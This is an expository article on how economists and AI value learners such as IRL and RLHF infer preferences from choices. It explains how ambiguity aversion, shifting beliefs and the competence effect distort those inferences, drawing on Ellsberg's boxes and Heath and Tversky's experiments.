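# Inferring human values from choices distorted by ambiguity, felt competence and the source of uncertainty

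## How choices are used to infer what people want

Economists have long treated people's choices as evidence of what they value, and researchers in artificial intelligence now do the same. An economist uses purchases to estimate what shoppers would give up for better quality. A company that trains a chatbot asks people which of two answers they prefer and adjusts the chatbot to produce more answers like the preferred one. Inferring what people want is harder when they don't know what each option will lead to. Their choices then depend on what they expect as well as what they want, and experiments since 1961 have found that these choices also depend on how people feel about the uncertainty itself.

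Suppose a patient with a painful knee must choose between two treatments. Doctors have used treatment A for decades, and it works for 60% of patients. Treatment B is new, and its trials were small and gave conflicting results. The doctor's best estimate is that B also works for 60% of patients, but the true rate could be 40% or 80%. The patient picks A.

The patient may value the outcomes differently because B leaves a scar even when it works. They may put B's chance of working at 50% rather than the doctor's 60%. Or they may accept the 60% estimate and value the outcomes equally, but dislike not knowing the true odds.

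To help, a doctor needs to know which reason the patient has. If a large new trial establishes that B's rate is exactly 60%, the patient who minds the scar will still refuse B. The patient who doubted B and the patient who disliked the unknown odds will both lose their reason for preferring A. So even a doctor who sees the same patient choose before and after the trial cannot tell whether that patient doubted B or disliked the unknown odds.

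Some patients avoid ambiguous treatments, meaning those whose odds are themselves unknown. Curley, Eraker and Yates (1984), in *An investigation of patients' reactions to therapeutic uncertainty*, put a hypothetical case of leg pain and stiffness to 306 outpatients and their spouses. Of these, 21.0% avoided an ambiguous treatment at a success rate they had already accepted for an unambiguous one, and 33.7% preferred to leave the decision to the physician. The questionnaire held the stated success rate constant, but it may not have held the patients' own beliefs constant, because telling people that an estimate is uncertain can change what they believe. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, asked people to imagine that their best estimate of the chance of a business loss was 90%, and to say whether they expected to revise it up or down. Of those told to feel confident in the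 estimate, 29% expected a lower figure, compared with 58% of those told that they were quite uncertain about it.

### Utilities and probabilities

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chose among the available options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which criticizes this approach, describes its promise as letting an observer derive what a person prefers from what they choose, and express how much they prefer it as a single number, the option's utility. Mathematical representation theorems give the conditions under which such numbers exist. For instance, the person's preferences must cover every pair of options and must not form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

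Simple choices are enough to infer how a person ranks options, but measuring how much more they value one than another requires choices involving gambles. Suppose a patient is indifferent between a certain moderate recovery and a treatment with a known 70% chance of full recovery and no change otherwise. If full recovery has a utility of 1, no change has a utility of 0, and the patient weighs each outcome by its probability, then moderate recovery must have a utility of 0.7.

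Outside casinos and well-studied treatments, however, nobody hands the chooser the odds. Subjective expected utility is the theory that people fill the gap themselves: a person weighs each outcome's utility by their own probability for it and picks the option with the largest sum. Wakker (2006), in *Uncertainty*, writes the value of an option that yields outcome x₁ if event E₁ happens, x₂ if E₂ happens, and so on, as

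P(E₁)U(x₁) + P(E₂)U(x₂) + … + P(Eₙ)U(xₙ),

where the events exclude one another and cover every possibility. P stands for what the person believes and U for what they want.

For the patient, treatment A is worth 0.6 × U(recovery) + 0.4 × U(no change). Treatment B's value has the same form, with the patient's own probability that B will work in place of 0.6. If recovery and failure are each worth the same under both treatments, the patient should pick A exactly when they think B is less than 60% likely to work. The theory can represent the scar as a lower U and the doubt as a lower P, but it has no term for disliking unknown odds.

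### Finding a belief by matching a bet

An economist who wants to know how likely a voter thinks the mayor is to win re-election could ask, and the answer would be the voter's judged probability. She could instead infer a probability from the voter's choices using the Ramsey–Savage method, which comes from an essay by Frank Ramsey published in 1931, after his death, and was developed by Leonard Savage in 1954. As Heath and Tversky describe it, an event has probability p for a person who is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if a red ball is drawn from a box in which a proportion p of the balls are red.

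So the economist offers the voter $100 if the mayor wins, or else $100 if a ball drawn from a box of 100 is red. With 20 red balls in the box the voter bets on the mayor, and with 60 they take the box. The economist adjusts the number until the voter does not care which bet they get. Say this happens at 40 red balls. Then

P(win) × U($100) + P(loss) × U($0) = 0.4 × U($100) + 0.6 × U($0),

and since P(win) and P(loss) add up to 1, the only solution is P(win) = 0.4. The utilities have dropped out. It makes no difference whether the voter is rich or poor, or how much a second $100 would please them, provided they like $100 better than nothing. For an even chance the economist does not need the box at all: as Wakker notes, a person who is indifferent between a prize if an event happens and the same prize if it does not must give the event a probability of 0.5.

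The economist Frank Knight had argued in 1921 that the probabilities of one-off events could not be measured, but this procedure measured them from behaviour alone. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) summed up the classical position as holding that for a "rational" man all uncertainties reduce to risks, meaning uncertainties with numerical odds.

The method has a built-in check. If the mayor's victory matches 40 red balls, the mayor's defeat should match 60, since the two probabilities must sum to 1. Many people fail this kind of check on Ellsberg's famous pair of boxes.

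Applied to the patient, the method keeps treatment B as it is and lowers A's known success rate until the patient hesitates between them, say at 50%. If the outcomes are equally good, the calculation gives P(B works) = 0.5. That is correct for the patient who doubts B. For the patient who believes the 60% and dislikes the missing information, the calculation gives the same 0.5, which misstates their belief. The method measures a decision weight, the weight that an event receives in a choice. In Heath and Tversky's example, someone may know that the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a pack of cards is 1 in 52 and still bet as if it were higher. Under subjective expected utility, the decision weight equals the believed probability, which is why the literature could for decades call both "subjective probability".

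### Running the choice backwards

A value learner is any method or system that infers what a person wants from their choices, demonstrations or comparisons. It usually takes the probabilities as given and solves for the utilities, whereas the economist with the box inferred a belief from a known prize.

To do this it needs a model of the chooser, a rule that gives the chance of each choice for any utilities the person might have. Real people are inconsistent, and a rule on which they always pick the best option would break down at the first slip. Hence the popularity of the Boltzmann choice model, in which the chance of picking option a is

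P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)).

The sum in the denominator runs over every available option b, and U is the option's expected utility if its outcome is uncertain. The number β ≥ 0 sets how reliably the person picks what is best for them. At β = 0 they choose at random. With two options whose utilities differ by 1, they choose the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3, and this approaches 100% as β grows. Some authors call β a temperature, which is confusing because a higher β means less noise. For a given β, mistakes become rarer as the difference in utility between the options grows.

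The formula has several justifications. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it for a person who settles for options that are on average within a fixed margin of the best. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann pattern is the most random, so it adds the fewest assumptions about the person. A wider margin gives a lower β.

The learner then uses Bayes' rule to raise its confidence in the utilities that made the observed choice likely. Suppose it is considering two hypotheses about a patient. Under the first, surgery is worth 2 to the patient and physiotherapy 1, and under the second the values are swapped. The learner starts with 50% confidence in each, and β = 1. The patient chooses surgery, which had a 73% chance under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, so the learner's confidence in the first rises to 73%.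 If the patient makes the same choice again, it rises to 88%, and after a third time to 95%. The size of these updates depends strongly on β. At β = 5, a single choice would have raised the learner's confidence to 99%, and at β = 0, no number of choices would have changed it.

When the person can choose between only two options, the formula simplifies. Dividing top and bottom by exp(βU(a)) gives

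P(a rather than b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(a) − U(b)))).

This is an S-shaped curve that depends only on the difference between the utilities. Setting β = 1 and writing r for reward in place of U gives the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) presents this as the widely used model for learning from people's comparisons of AI outputs. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the choice probabilities, so comparisons can show only how much better one output is than another.

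### Demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring from an agent's behaviour the reward function it is pursuing. A reward function gives a number to each thing that can happen, and plays the role of utility. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person shows a robot how to reach a goal in a room by walking around a rug on the floor. The robot treats this route as a choice from all the routes the person could have walked, and discards reward functions on which stepping on the rug is good or reaching the goal is bad. Because behaviour unfolds over time, IRL scores each action by the total reward the person can expect from that point on, which requires probabilities for what each action leads to. According to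 Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most IRL algorithms assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, follows the Boltzmann rule, or maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably. They also relate IRL to revealed preference.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training an AI system on people's comparisons of its outputs, and companies use it to make language models more helpful and less harmful. In the standard pipeline described by Liu and colleagues, developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. They then show human labellers two answers to the same question and record which one each labeller prefers. Next they fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers, by choosing the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable under the pairwise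 formula. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing too much. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Comparisons are popular because it is much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect one.

Labellers, like patients, often choose without knowing all the facts. Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which two models were asked who is president of South Africa. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The labeller preferred the second answer. They may have known that Ramaphosa held the office, found the answer more believable without being sure, or simply liked the caution. The pairwise formula represents all of these possible reasons only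 as a difference in reward.

### What the methods take for granted

In their standard forms, the Ramsey–Savage method, IRL and RLHF all assume that once the outcomes and their probabilities are fixed, nothing else about the uncertainty affects what a person chooses, apart from random noise. Under this assumption, it does not matter whether a 60% probability comes from decades of records or a doctor's educated guess, or whether the person choosing feels competent in the subject.

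Under this assumption, if a patient believes that treatments A and B are both 60% likely to work, and the outcomes are the same, the two treatments have equal expected utility. The Boltzmann formula then gives each a 50% chance of being chosen for every value of β, so adding noise cannot explain why a patient reliably picks A. Suppose that 80 out of 100 such patients pick A. A learner that takes both success rates as 60%, with β = 1, can match that figure only by making A's utility about 1.39 higher than B's. It would infer that these patients prefer what treatment A does for them, even if they all think the outcomes are identical.

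The problem remains even if the modeller gives up expected utility for known odds. For example, people often treat a small known chance of winning as if it were larger, and a modeller can allow for that by adjusting the probabilities before multiplying them by the utilities. But if the same adjustment applies to every 60% event, whatever its source, A and B still come out equal. Wakker describes this intermediate position, which decision theorists call probabilistic sophistication. The person assigns their own probabilities to events with unknown odds, then chooses exactly as they would if the odds were known.

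Applied researchers routinely rely on this assumption. According to *Ambiguity preferences for health* (Attema, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, 2018), health economists generally assume that patients who don't know the odds decide as if their own beliefs were known probabilities. The paper tests this with 65 students, who made hypothetical choices between prospects of longer or shorter life, some with known probabilities and some without. Not knowing the odds made no difference when the students stood to gain years of life, but it made them more pessimistic when they stood to lose years.

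## Ambiguity aversion: preferring known odds to unknown ones

When a patient believes that two treatments both work 60% of the time but picks the one with the longer record, an observer can suspect that the patient secretly doubts the other. Daniel Ellsberg's two-box problem removes that suspicion by making the options symmetrical. In the version Heath and Tversky describe, one box holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and the other holds 100 red and green balls in an unknown proportion. A person picks a box, guesses a colour, draws a ball without looking, and wins $20 if the guess is correct. Ellsberg argued that people prefer to bet on the first box, even though they don't care which colour they bet on in either box.

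No probabilities fit these preferences. Let R and G be the person's probabilities of drawing red and green from the unknown box.

1. They would rather bet on red from the known box than on red from the unknown one, so R < 0.5.
2. They would rather bet on green from the known box than on green from the unknown one, so G < 0.5.
3. Therefore R + G < 1. But every ball is red or green, so R + G = 1, which is a contradiction.

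An economist using the Ramsey–Savage method might find that someone values a bet on red from the unknown box as much as a bet on a box with 40 winning balls out of 100, and values a bet on green the same. She would then infer a probability of 0.4 for each color, and these add up to 0.8.

Ellsberg's other well-known problem uses a box of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black with the same prize. They also tend to prefer a bet on black or yellow, which covers exactly 60 balls, to a bet on red or yellow with the same prize. The first preference implies that they consider red more likely than black, but the second implies the opposite, since yellow wins under both bets in the second pair.

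Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, points out that Ellsberg ran no formal experiments, though many researchers have since replicated his finding in properly designed ones. Ellsberg reported that very few people changed their minds after he explained which axioms they were violating. Whether they should have is a separate question from whether the preference exists.

### Risk aversion and pessimism

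Choosing the known box isn't risk aversion in the economist's sense, though people who choose it often say they are avoiding risk. A risk-averse person might take a sure $9 over an even chance of $20. Here, both boxes pay either $20 or nothing, and someone who thinks red and green are equally likely in the unknown box has an even chance of winning with either.

Whelan makes the same point using variance, which measures how spread out the possible results are. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If the chance of winning is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the known box. Suppose the unknown box has either 20% or 80% winning balls, with equal probability. In either case the result is easier to predict than a coin toss, and the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Not knowing which case holds adds the variance of p itself, which is 0.3² = 0.09, so the total is again 0.25. The total variance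 always depends only on the average of the probabilities the person considers possible.

Whelan finds that this surprises people, and suggests that some of what researchers label ambiguity aversion may come from misjudging the risk. The mistake is understandable, because the result holds only for a single bet. If someone draws twice from the 20%-or-80% box, putting the first ball back, their chances of winning both times and of losing both times are each (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 34%, compared with 25% for the known box. Anyone who deals repeatedly with the same supplier or surgeon, without knowing how reliable they are, does face extra risk.

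Pessimism about one colour would produce a different pattern. Someone who suspects the unknown box is short of red balls should avoid betting on red from it and be keen to bet on green. Letting people choose which colour to bet on also protects them against an experimenter who has stacked the box.

### Two models of the attitude

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, in which a person considers a set of probabilities instead of a single one and values each option by the worst of them. For a bet that the person wins with probability p, where p could be anything in the set C, the value is

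V = the smallest value of pU(win) + (1 − p)U(lose) for any p in C.

Suppose a person's utility is proportional to money, and they think the unknown box holds between 30% and 70% winning balls. A $20 bet on it is worth 0.3 × $20 = $6, compared with 0.5 × $20 = $10 for the known box. The range is the same if they switch colours, so the other bet is also worth $6. The contradiction disappears because the person assumes few red balls when valuing a bet on red, and few green balls when valuing a bet on green. *Choosing how to choose* states the rule formally and shows that it selects Ellsberg's pair of choices, which expected utility cannot do with any single probability.

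Many people are less cautious than this. A common extension takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With a weight of 0.6 on the worst case, the unknown box is worth 0.6 × $6 + 0.4 × $14 = $9.20. If the weight on the worst case is below one half, the person prefers the unknown box to the known one.

The smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, allows the person to think some of the possible boxes likelier than others. They have a second-order distribution, meaning a probability m(p) for each possible proportion p of winning balls. They work out the expected utility EU(p) of the bet for each p, transform it with a function φ, and then take the average:

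V = Σ m(p) φ(EU(p)).

If φ is a straight line, this reduces to subjective expected utility, and only the average probability matters. If φ flattens out as it rises, a bad box lowers the value by more than an equally good box raises it, so the person dislikes ambiguity. If φ gets steeper as it rises, the person likes ambiguity.

Suppose φ is the square root and the person thinks the box is equally likely to have 30% or 70% winning balls. The bet's expected value is then $6 or $14. The average of √6 and √14 is about 3.10, the square root of 9.58, so the bet is worth $9.58. The table compares this value with the maxmin value as the two possible proportions move apart.

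| Possible shares of winning balls | Maxmin value | Smooth value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% only | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 40% or 60% | $8.00 | $9.90 |
| 30% or 70% | $6.00 | $9.58 |
| 20% or 80% | $4.00 | $9.00 |
| 10% or 90% | $2.00 | $8.00 |

How likely the person thinks each possible box is matters only in the smooth model. If the person is 90% sure that the box is half and half, and splits the remaining 10% between the 30% and 70% boxes, the smooth value rises to $9.96. The maxmin value stays at $6 because the 30% box is still possible. *Making Decisions with Limited Information* (Dennison, 2023) uses this difference to test the models.

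The smooth model also provides a measure of how strong ambiguity aversion is: the ambiguity premium, which is how much less a bet is worth because its odds are unknown. In the 30%-or-70% example, the premium is $0.42. Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018), in *The Strength of Sensitivity to Ambiguity*, estimated each subject's beliefs about the uncertain events, then calculated that subject's premium. Both the beliefs and the premiums varied considerably from person to person.

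### How common it is

Ambiguity aversion is common but far from universal. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) cites a 2015 review by Oechssler and Roomets of 40 experiments on Ellsberg's boxes, in which slightly more than half of the subjects were ambiguity averse. Dennison also cites a 2023 online study by Chapman and colleagues, in which 71% were. Dennison's own online sample of 298 people, which matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity, was ambiguity seeking on the whole. The participants in *Comparing descriptive and theoretical models of decision-making under uncertainty* were risk averse, but on the whole they were also ambiguity seeking and would pay slightly more for a lottery when more of it was unknown.

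*What I Disbelieve* itself reports a figure of only 6.4%, with most participants neutral. But its experiments measured how strongly people disbelieved that an event would happen, a simpler task that the paper notes may have influenced the result. The low figure is compatible with widespread ambiguity aversion in betting. As Heath and Tversky stress, Ellsberg's example shows that people prefer to bet on the clear event, not that they think it more probable.

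The way experimenters pay people can also hide ambiguity aversion. Suppose an experimenter asks someone to choose between the boxes for a bet on red, asks again for a bet on green, and then tosses a coin to decide which bet counts. A person who picks the unknown box both times has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the box contains. If they see this, they have no reason to avoid the unknown box, however much they dislike ambiguity. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their choices as a single problem in this way.

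Averages can mislead because people differ so much. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) tests expected utility and its rivals separately for each person, using data in which people divided a budget among three possible outcomes, two of which had unknown odds. People could avoid the ambiguity completely by arranging to receive the same amount under both of those outcomes, and smaller adjustments in that direction indicated weaker aversion.

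The relationship between ambiguity aversion and risk aversion is less clear. Dennison cites several experiments that found the two unrelated, but *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments*, based on a representative sample of investors, found them correlated. It also found that investors who disliked ambiguity in one asset tended to dislike it in the others, whether the asset was a familiar share, a stock index or a cryptocurrency. But the amount of ambiguity they perceived varied from asset to asset, and financially literate investors perceived less.

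The same person may also avoid ambiguity in one bet and seek it in another. *ZOOMING IN ON AMBIGUITY ATTITUDES* notes that Ellsberg suspected people might seek ambiguity when events are unlikely, and that several later studies confirmed this for events with a 10% to 30% chance. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, ran two experiments on stock indices and found that people avoided ambiguity when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely, and sought it when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely.

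A weighted average of the worst and best cases can produce this pattern, but pure maxmin can't, because a person who always assumes the worst never seeks ambiguity. Suppose a box holds balls of ten colours in an unknown mixture, and a person considers every mixture possible and puts a weight of 0.6 on the worst case and 0.4 on the best. For a prize on any one colour, the chance of winning is 0% at worst and 100% at best, so they treat the bet as a 40% chance and prefer it to a known 10%. The worst and best cases are the same for a prize on any nine of the colours, so they treat that bet as a 40% chance too, and much prefer a known 90%. For losses, the worst case is a 100% chance of losing, so they treat either bet as a 60% chance of losing, which is worse than a known 10% and better than a known 90%.

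The same person would also avoid ambiguity when a loss has an even chance, but the evidence for this is weaker. According to *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency*, most studies find ambiguity aversion for gains of moderate to high probability. Only a minority find it for losses of similar probability, and the others report neutrality or ambiguity seeking. Health may be different, since the students in Attema and colleagues' experiment showed the reverse pattern for years of life.

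Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein, in *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity*, offer a psychological reason why ambiguity aversion might reverse. Betting draws a person's attention to a question they can't answer. They avoid the bet when they dislike thinking about the question, and may seek it out when they enjoy doing so.

### When vague information changes the probability

Many experiments create ambiguity by telling people an estimate is unreliable. This can also change what they believe, as the earlier example of a 90% chance of a business loss showed. Heath and Tversky asked the same question about a 1% chance that a defective product would cost an insured business $100,000. Of those told to feel confident in the estimate, 45% expected to revise it upwards, compared with 75% of those told they were quite uncertain about it. When the estimate came from independent observers, the figures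 were 46% and 80%.

These people were being reasonable, because an estimate of 1% can be far too low but too high by at most one percentage point. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is 1%, a 10% chance that it is zero and a 10% chance that it is 10%. Their average probability is 1.8%, so the expected loss is $1,800 instead of $1,000. An insurer who charges more for the vaguer risk might simply be charging for a higher probability.

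For a stated probability of 90%, the shift goes the other way, and the vaguer loss looks less likely. A shift towards the middle therefore makes people avoid vague unlikely losses and accept vague likely ones, a pattern that earlier experimenters had observed and attributed to attitudes to ambiguity. The same shift makes vague unlikely gains more attractive and vague likely gains less attractive, so it can reproduce the whole fourfold pattern.

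In an unpublished study whose data Heath and Tversky report, Parayre and Kahneman compared clear events, such as drawing a red ball from a box with 90% red balls, with vague ones, such as drawing a red ball from a box with between 80% and 100% red balls. In one part, people judged which event was more probable, using a scale based on the length of a line so that nobody had to give a number. In the other, people chose which event they would rather bet on. Where percentages in the table don't add up to 100%, the remaining people rated the two events equally.

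| Clear event | Vague event | More probable: clear / vague | Preferred for winning $100: clear / vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 28% / 47% | 12% / 74% |
| 50% | 0–100% | 38% / 22% | 60% / 26% |
| 90% | 80–100% | 50% / 21% | 50% / 34% |

At 90%, people preferred the clear event, but they also judged it more probable, so their choices are not evidence of ambiguity aversion. At the low end, they preferred the vague event and judged it more probable. The preference was stronger than the judgement, so it may partly reflect real ambiguity seeking, although the comparison is rough because the betting task used different probabilities (7.5% and 0–15%). Ambiguity aversion is clearest at 50%, where the difference in judged probability was not statistically significant but more than twice as many people preferred the clear bet as the vague one. The preference was just as strong when people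 stood to lose $100, with 60% preferring the clear event and 21% the vague one.

Shifting beliefs can't fully explain choices at the extremes either. Baillon and Bleichrodt's subjects violated probabilistic sophistication, so no set of probabilities could account for their choices.

A recent preprint, *Ambiguity Preferences Are Distinct from Beliefs About Risk*, offers another belief-based explanation, concluding that ambiguity avoidance often reflects imprecise beliefs rather than an inherent dislike of uncertainty. In its two experiments, with 53 and 298 participants, people learned by experience which outcomes went with which colours and then chose between options that varied in ambiguity. Those whose inferred beliefs were more dispersed were more likely to avoid the ambiguous options.

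Dennison's dissertation describes the same task with samples of the same sizes, so the data are probably the same, but its results are more complicated. Participants first made 20 choices for each of three colours between a sure $3 and a lottery for $7 with a stated chance of winning. For one colour, most of those chances were near 0% or 100%, and for another most were near 50%. Dennison then hid the chances and showed only the colour. The range of possible chances was the same for both colours, so plain maxmin predicts no difference between them. The smaller sample avoided the colour with the widely spread chances, as the smooth model predicts for an ambiguity-averse person. The larger sample leaned the other way, with the odds of rejecting the hidden lottery about a quarter lower for the widely spread colour.

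In the larger sample, participants who had seen the narrow colour first also remembered the wide one as more spread out, but this made no detectable difference to their choices. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because the preprint compares people with each other and the dissertation compares colours. Together they suggest that the spread of a person's beliefs affects their choices, but the direction of the effect is still unclear.

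Dispersed beliefs also can't explain avoidance on their own. In the smooth model with a linear φ, spreading out a person's beliefs without changing their average doesn't change the value of the bet. Dispersion can explain why one person avoids a bet more than another only if that person dislikes dispersion or their average belief also differs.

Researchers often fit a formula that obscures the distinction between preferences and beliefs. *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* starts from a 50% chance of winning and adds β × A/2, where A is the hidden share of the gamble. With A = 0.4 and β = −1, the chance falls to 30%, the worst case in the maxmin example. The paper calls β an ambiguity preference, but it says people with a negative β believe that the hidden part contains more losing than winning outcomes. People do form such beliefs. *Uncertain choices with asymmetric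 information* considers a strategy in which a suspicious participant assumes that the hidden tokens are the reverse of the visible ones, so many visible winners imply many hidden losers.

*Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice* compares this kind of formula with one that leaves the probability alone and subtracts a fixed penalty for ambiguity. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the prize. If ambiguity cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 30%, it lowers the bet's value by $4 for a $20 prize and by $8 for a $40 prize, whereas a fixed penalty stays the same. Someone who expects the hidden balls to be losers and someone who is only guarding against that possibility will still look the same at any prize, because both bet as if the chance were 30%. Switching the winning colour can help distinguish them, since a person who believes that most of the hidden balls are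 green should be glad to bet on green.

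## The competence effect: preferring to bet on what one knows about

Most of the bets so far have involved boxes of balls or estimates supplied by an experimenter. Elsewhere, people usually have to rely on their own judgement. Heath and Tversky found that people who feel they know a subject well tend to prefer betting on their judgement to betting on a box that offers the same probability. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people disliked unknown odds. A football fan who gives a team a 70% chance of winning can't be sure that 70% is right, whereas a box with 70 red balls out of 100 offers exactly a 70% chance of drawing red, so a fan who dislikes unknown odds should prefer the box.

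The competence hypothesis holds that when a person judges two events equally likely, they would rather bet on the one from the area where they feel more knowledgeable. This feeling depends on how much they know compared with how much there is to know. Familiarity and experience strengthen it, while noticing that they lack relevant information weakens it, especially if other people have that information. The comparative ignorance hypothesis later developed this last point.

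The hypothesis also explains why people avoid betting on Ellsberg's unknown box. Somebody could know how many red balls it contains, but the chooser doesn't, so betting on it makes them feel ignorant. Ambiguity aversion explains this choice equally well, but it wrongly predicts the fan's choice.

In a 1971 experiment by William Howell, which Heath and Tversky describe, people had to hit a target with a dart and get a roulette wheel to stop on a marked section. Someone who hit the target 75% of the time, with 40% of the wheel marked, had a 30% chance of doing both. Howell made one part easier and the other harder while keeping the overall chance the same. The players knew the wheel's odds but not their own chance of hitting the target, so anyone who disliked ambiguity should have wanted an easy throw and a difficult wheel. Instead, 87% of the choices favoured relying on skill.

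### Betting on one's own answers

In Heath and Tversky's first experiment, 55 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as history, geography and sport. Each question had four possible answers, and the students rated their confidence in the one they picked, from 25% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. They then chose between betting on their answer and playing a lottery whose chance of winning equalled their stated confidence. For example, a student who was 75% confident could bet on being right or on drawing one of 75 winning chips from a bag of 100. Some students were paid $1.50 for each win.

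A student who cares only about the chance of winning has no reason to prefer either bet, and one who dislikes ambiguity should always take the lottery. The table shows how often the students bet on their answers.

| Confidence in the answer | Playing for cash | Not playing for cash |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Between 50% and 75% | 42% | 43% |
| 75% to 100% | 55% | 69% |

The students mostly chose the lottery when their confidence was below about 65%, and their own answers when it was higher. Heath and Tversky repeated the experiment with lotteries whose odds were slightly better or worse than the students' stated confidence. On high-confidence questions, the students still chose their own answers 70% of the time when the lottery had a 6% higher chance of winning.

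These results don't show that knowledge matters, because the students' confidence and knowledge rose together. Perhaps people just distort the confidence scale. To separate confidence from knowledge, Heath and Tversky asked people to rate their knowledge of each event as well as its probability. Twenty students predicted 14 football games a week for five weeks, and 100 volunteers at the 1988 Republican National Convention estimated George Bush's chances of carrying each of 13 states in the presidential election. Among predictions with the same stated probability, people were more willing to bet on those they felt they knew more about. For their home state, 70% of the volunteers chose their own prediction over the lottery.

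The third experiment tested another possible explanation, that people bet on their own judgement whenever they think they will probably be right. Its 108 students answered open-ended questions, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture, where even a well-informed guess could easily be wrong. When students gave their guess less than an even chance, they preferred betting on it to a matched lottery 61% of the time if they felt they knew the subject, compared with 36% if they didn't. For guesses with at least an even chance, the figures were 69% and 58%.

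But knowing about a subject did not make every bet on it attractive. For half of the questions in the first experiment, the students chose between betting that their own answer was wrong and playing a lottery with matching odds. They bet against themselves only 40.5% of the time, and their confidence made no difference. They may have disliked betting against their own beliefs or found it awkward to bet on the three remaining answers at once.

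### Experts and familiar facts

The fourth experiment compared bets on a topic each person felt strong in with bets on one they felt weak in. Heath and Tversky asked 110 psychology students to rate their knowledge of politics and football, and invited the 25 who rated themselves above the midpoint of the scale on one topic and below it on the other. The 23 who took part predicted 20 football games and 20 state results in the 1988 election, under a payment rule that rewarded accurate probabilities. They later ranked sets of three bets with the same stated chance of winning: a prediction on their strong topic, one on their weak topic, and a lottery. The table covers all 345 rankings.

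| Type of bet | Times ranked first | Mean rank (1 is best) | Share of bets that would have won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong subject | 192 | 1.64 | 60% |
| Lottery | 74 | 2.12 | 69% |
| Weak subject | 79 | 2.23 | 64% |

No single attitude to ambiguity can produce this order. Both kinds of prediction had vague odds, so someone who dislikes vague odds would rank the lottery first, and someone who likes them would rank it last.

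Heath and Tversky estimated that preferring the strong subject cost the students 15% of their expected earnings, although 60% is only 13% below 69%. The students earned less because they overestimated their chances, most of all in their strong subject. This also answers the objection that experts understate their chances, which would make a bet on their own prediction better than the matched lottery.

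The fifth experiment did not state any probabilities. Sixty-eight Stanford University students said how much cash each of 12 bets was worth to them. Each bet paid $15 if a particular statement was true. Half of the students priced a bet that the air distance between New York and San Francisco was more than 2,500 miles, and the other half priced a bet that it was less. They did the same for less familiar facts, such as whether Beijing and Bangkok were more or less than 3,000 miles apart. If the students valued bets at their expected payout, the prices of the two bets in each pair should have averaged $7.50, since one of the two statements had to be true.

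The students' prices averaged $7.12 for the familiar facts and $5.96 for the unfamiliar ones, a premium of nearly 20%. They valued a coin toss for the same prize at $7. In one pair, the median price was $7.50 for a bet that more than 85% of Stanford undergraduates received campus housing and $10 for the opposite bet. For a similar question about the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the medians were $3 and $7. Doubting a statement should lower the price of a bet on it and raise the price of the opposite bet, so beliefs alone can't explain why students priced both Nevada bets at less than either Stanford bet. Anyone inferring beliefs from prices like these therefore faces the same problem as with Ellsberg's boxes.

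Risk aversion could explain only part of the difference in average prices. People probably had firmer beliefs about the familiar facts, and firmer beliefs can raise the average. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the money they win. They would pay $3.75 for either side of a question on which they have no idea. If they were 80% sure of the answer, they would pay $9.60 for one side and $0.60 for the other, an average of $5.10. But risk aversion can't explain why the students priced the unfamiliar bets about a dollar below the coin toss, because under expected utility it never pushes the average price of two opposite bets below the price of a coin toss.

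### Pride, blame and habit

Heath and Tversky argue that people bet for credit as well as money. A football expert can credit their knowledge when they pick the winner and call the result an upset when they pick the loser. A novice who picks the winner was just lucky, and one who picks the loser has shown their ignorance. Nobody earns much credit or blame for the result of a lottery.

For example, suppose a lottery, an expert's bet and a novice's bet each offer a 60% chance of $20. The lottery is worth 0.6 × $20 = $12. If the expert's pride at being right is worth $3 and their embarrassment at being wrong is as bad as losing $1, their bet is worth 0.6 × $23 − 0.4 × $1 = $13.40. If the novice feels no pride at being right but embarrassment as bad as losing $3 at being wrong, their bet is worth 0.6 × $20 − 0.4 × $3 = $10.80. The expert's bet is worth the most and the novice's the least, which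 is the same order as in the experiment with football and politics. The order could change where people expect an expert to know all the facts, since Heath and Tversky accept that mistakes there probably embarrass experts more than novices.

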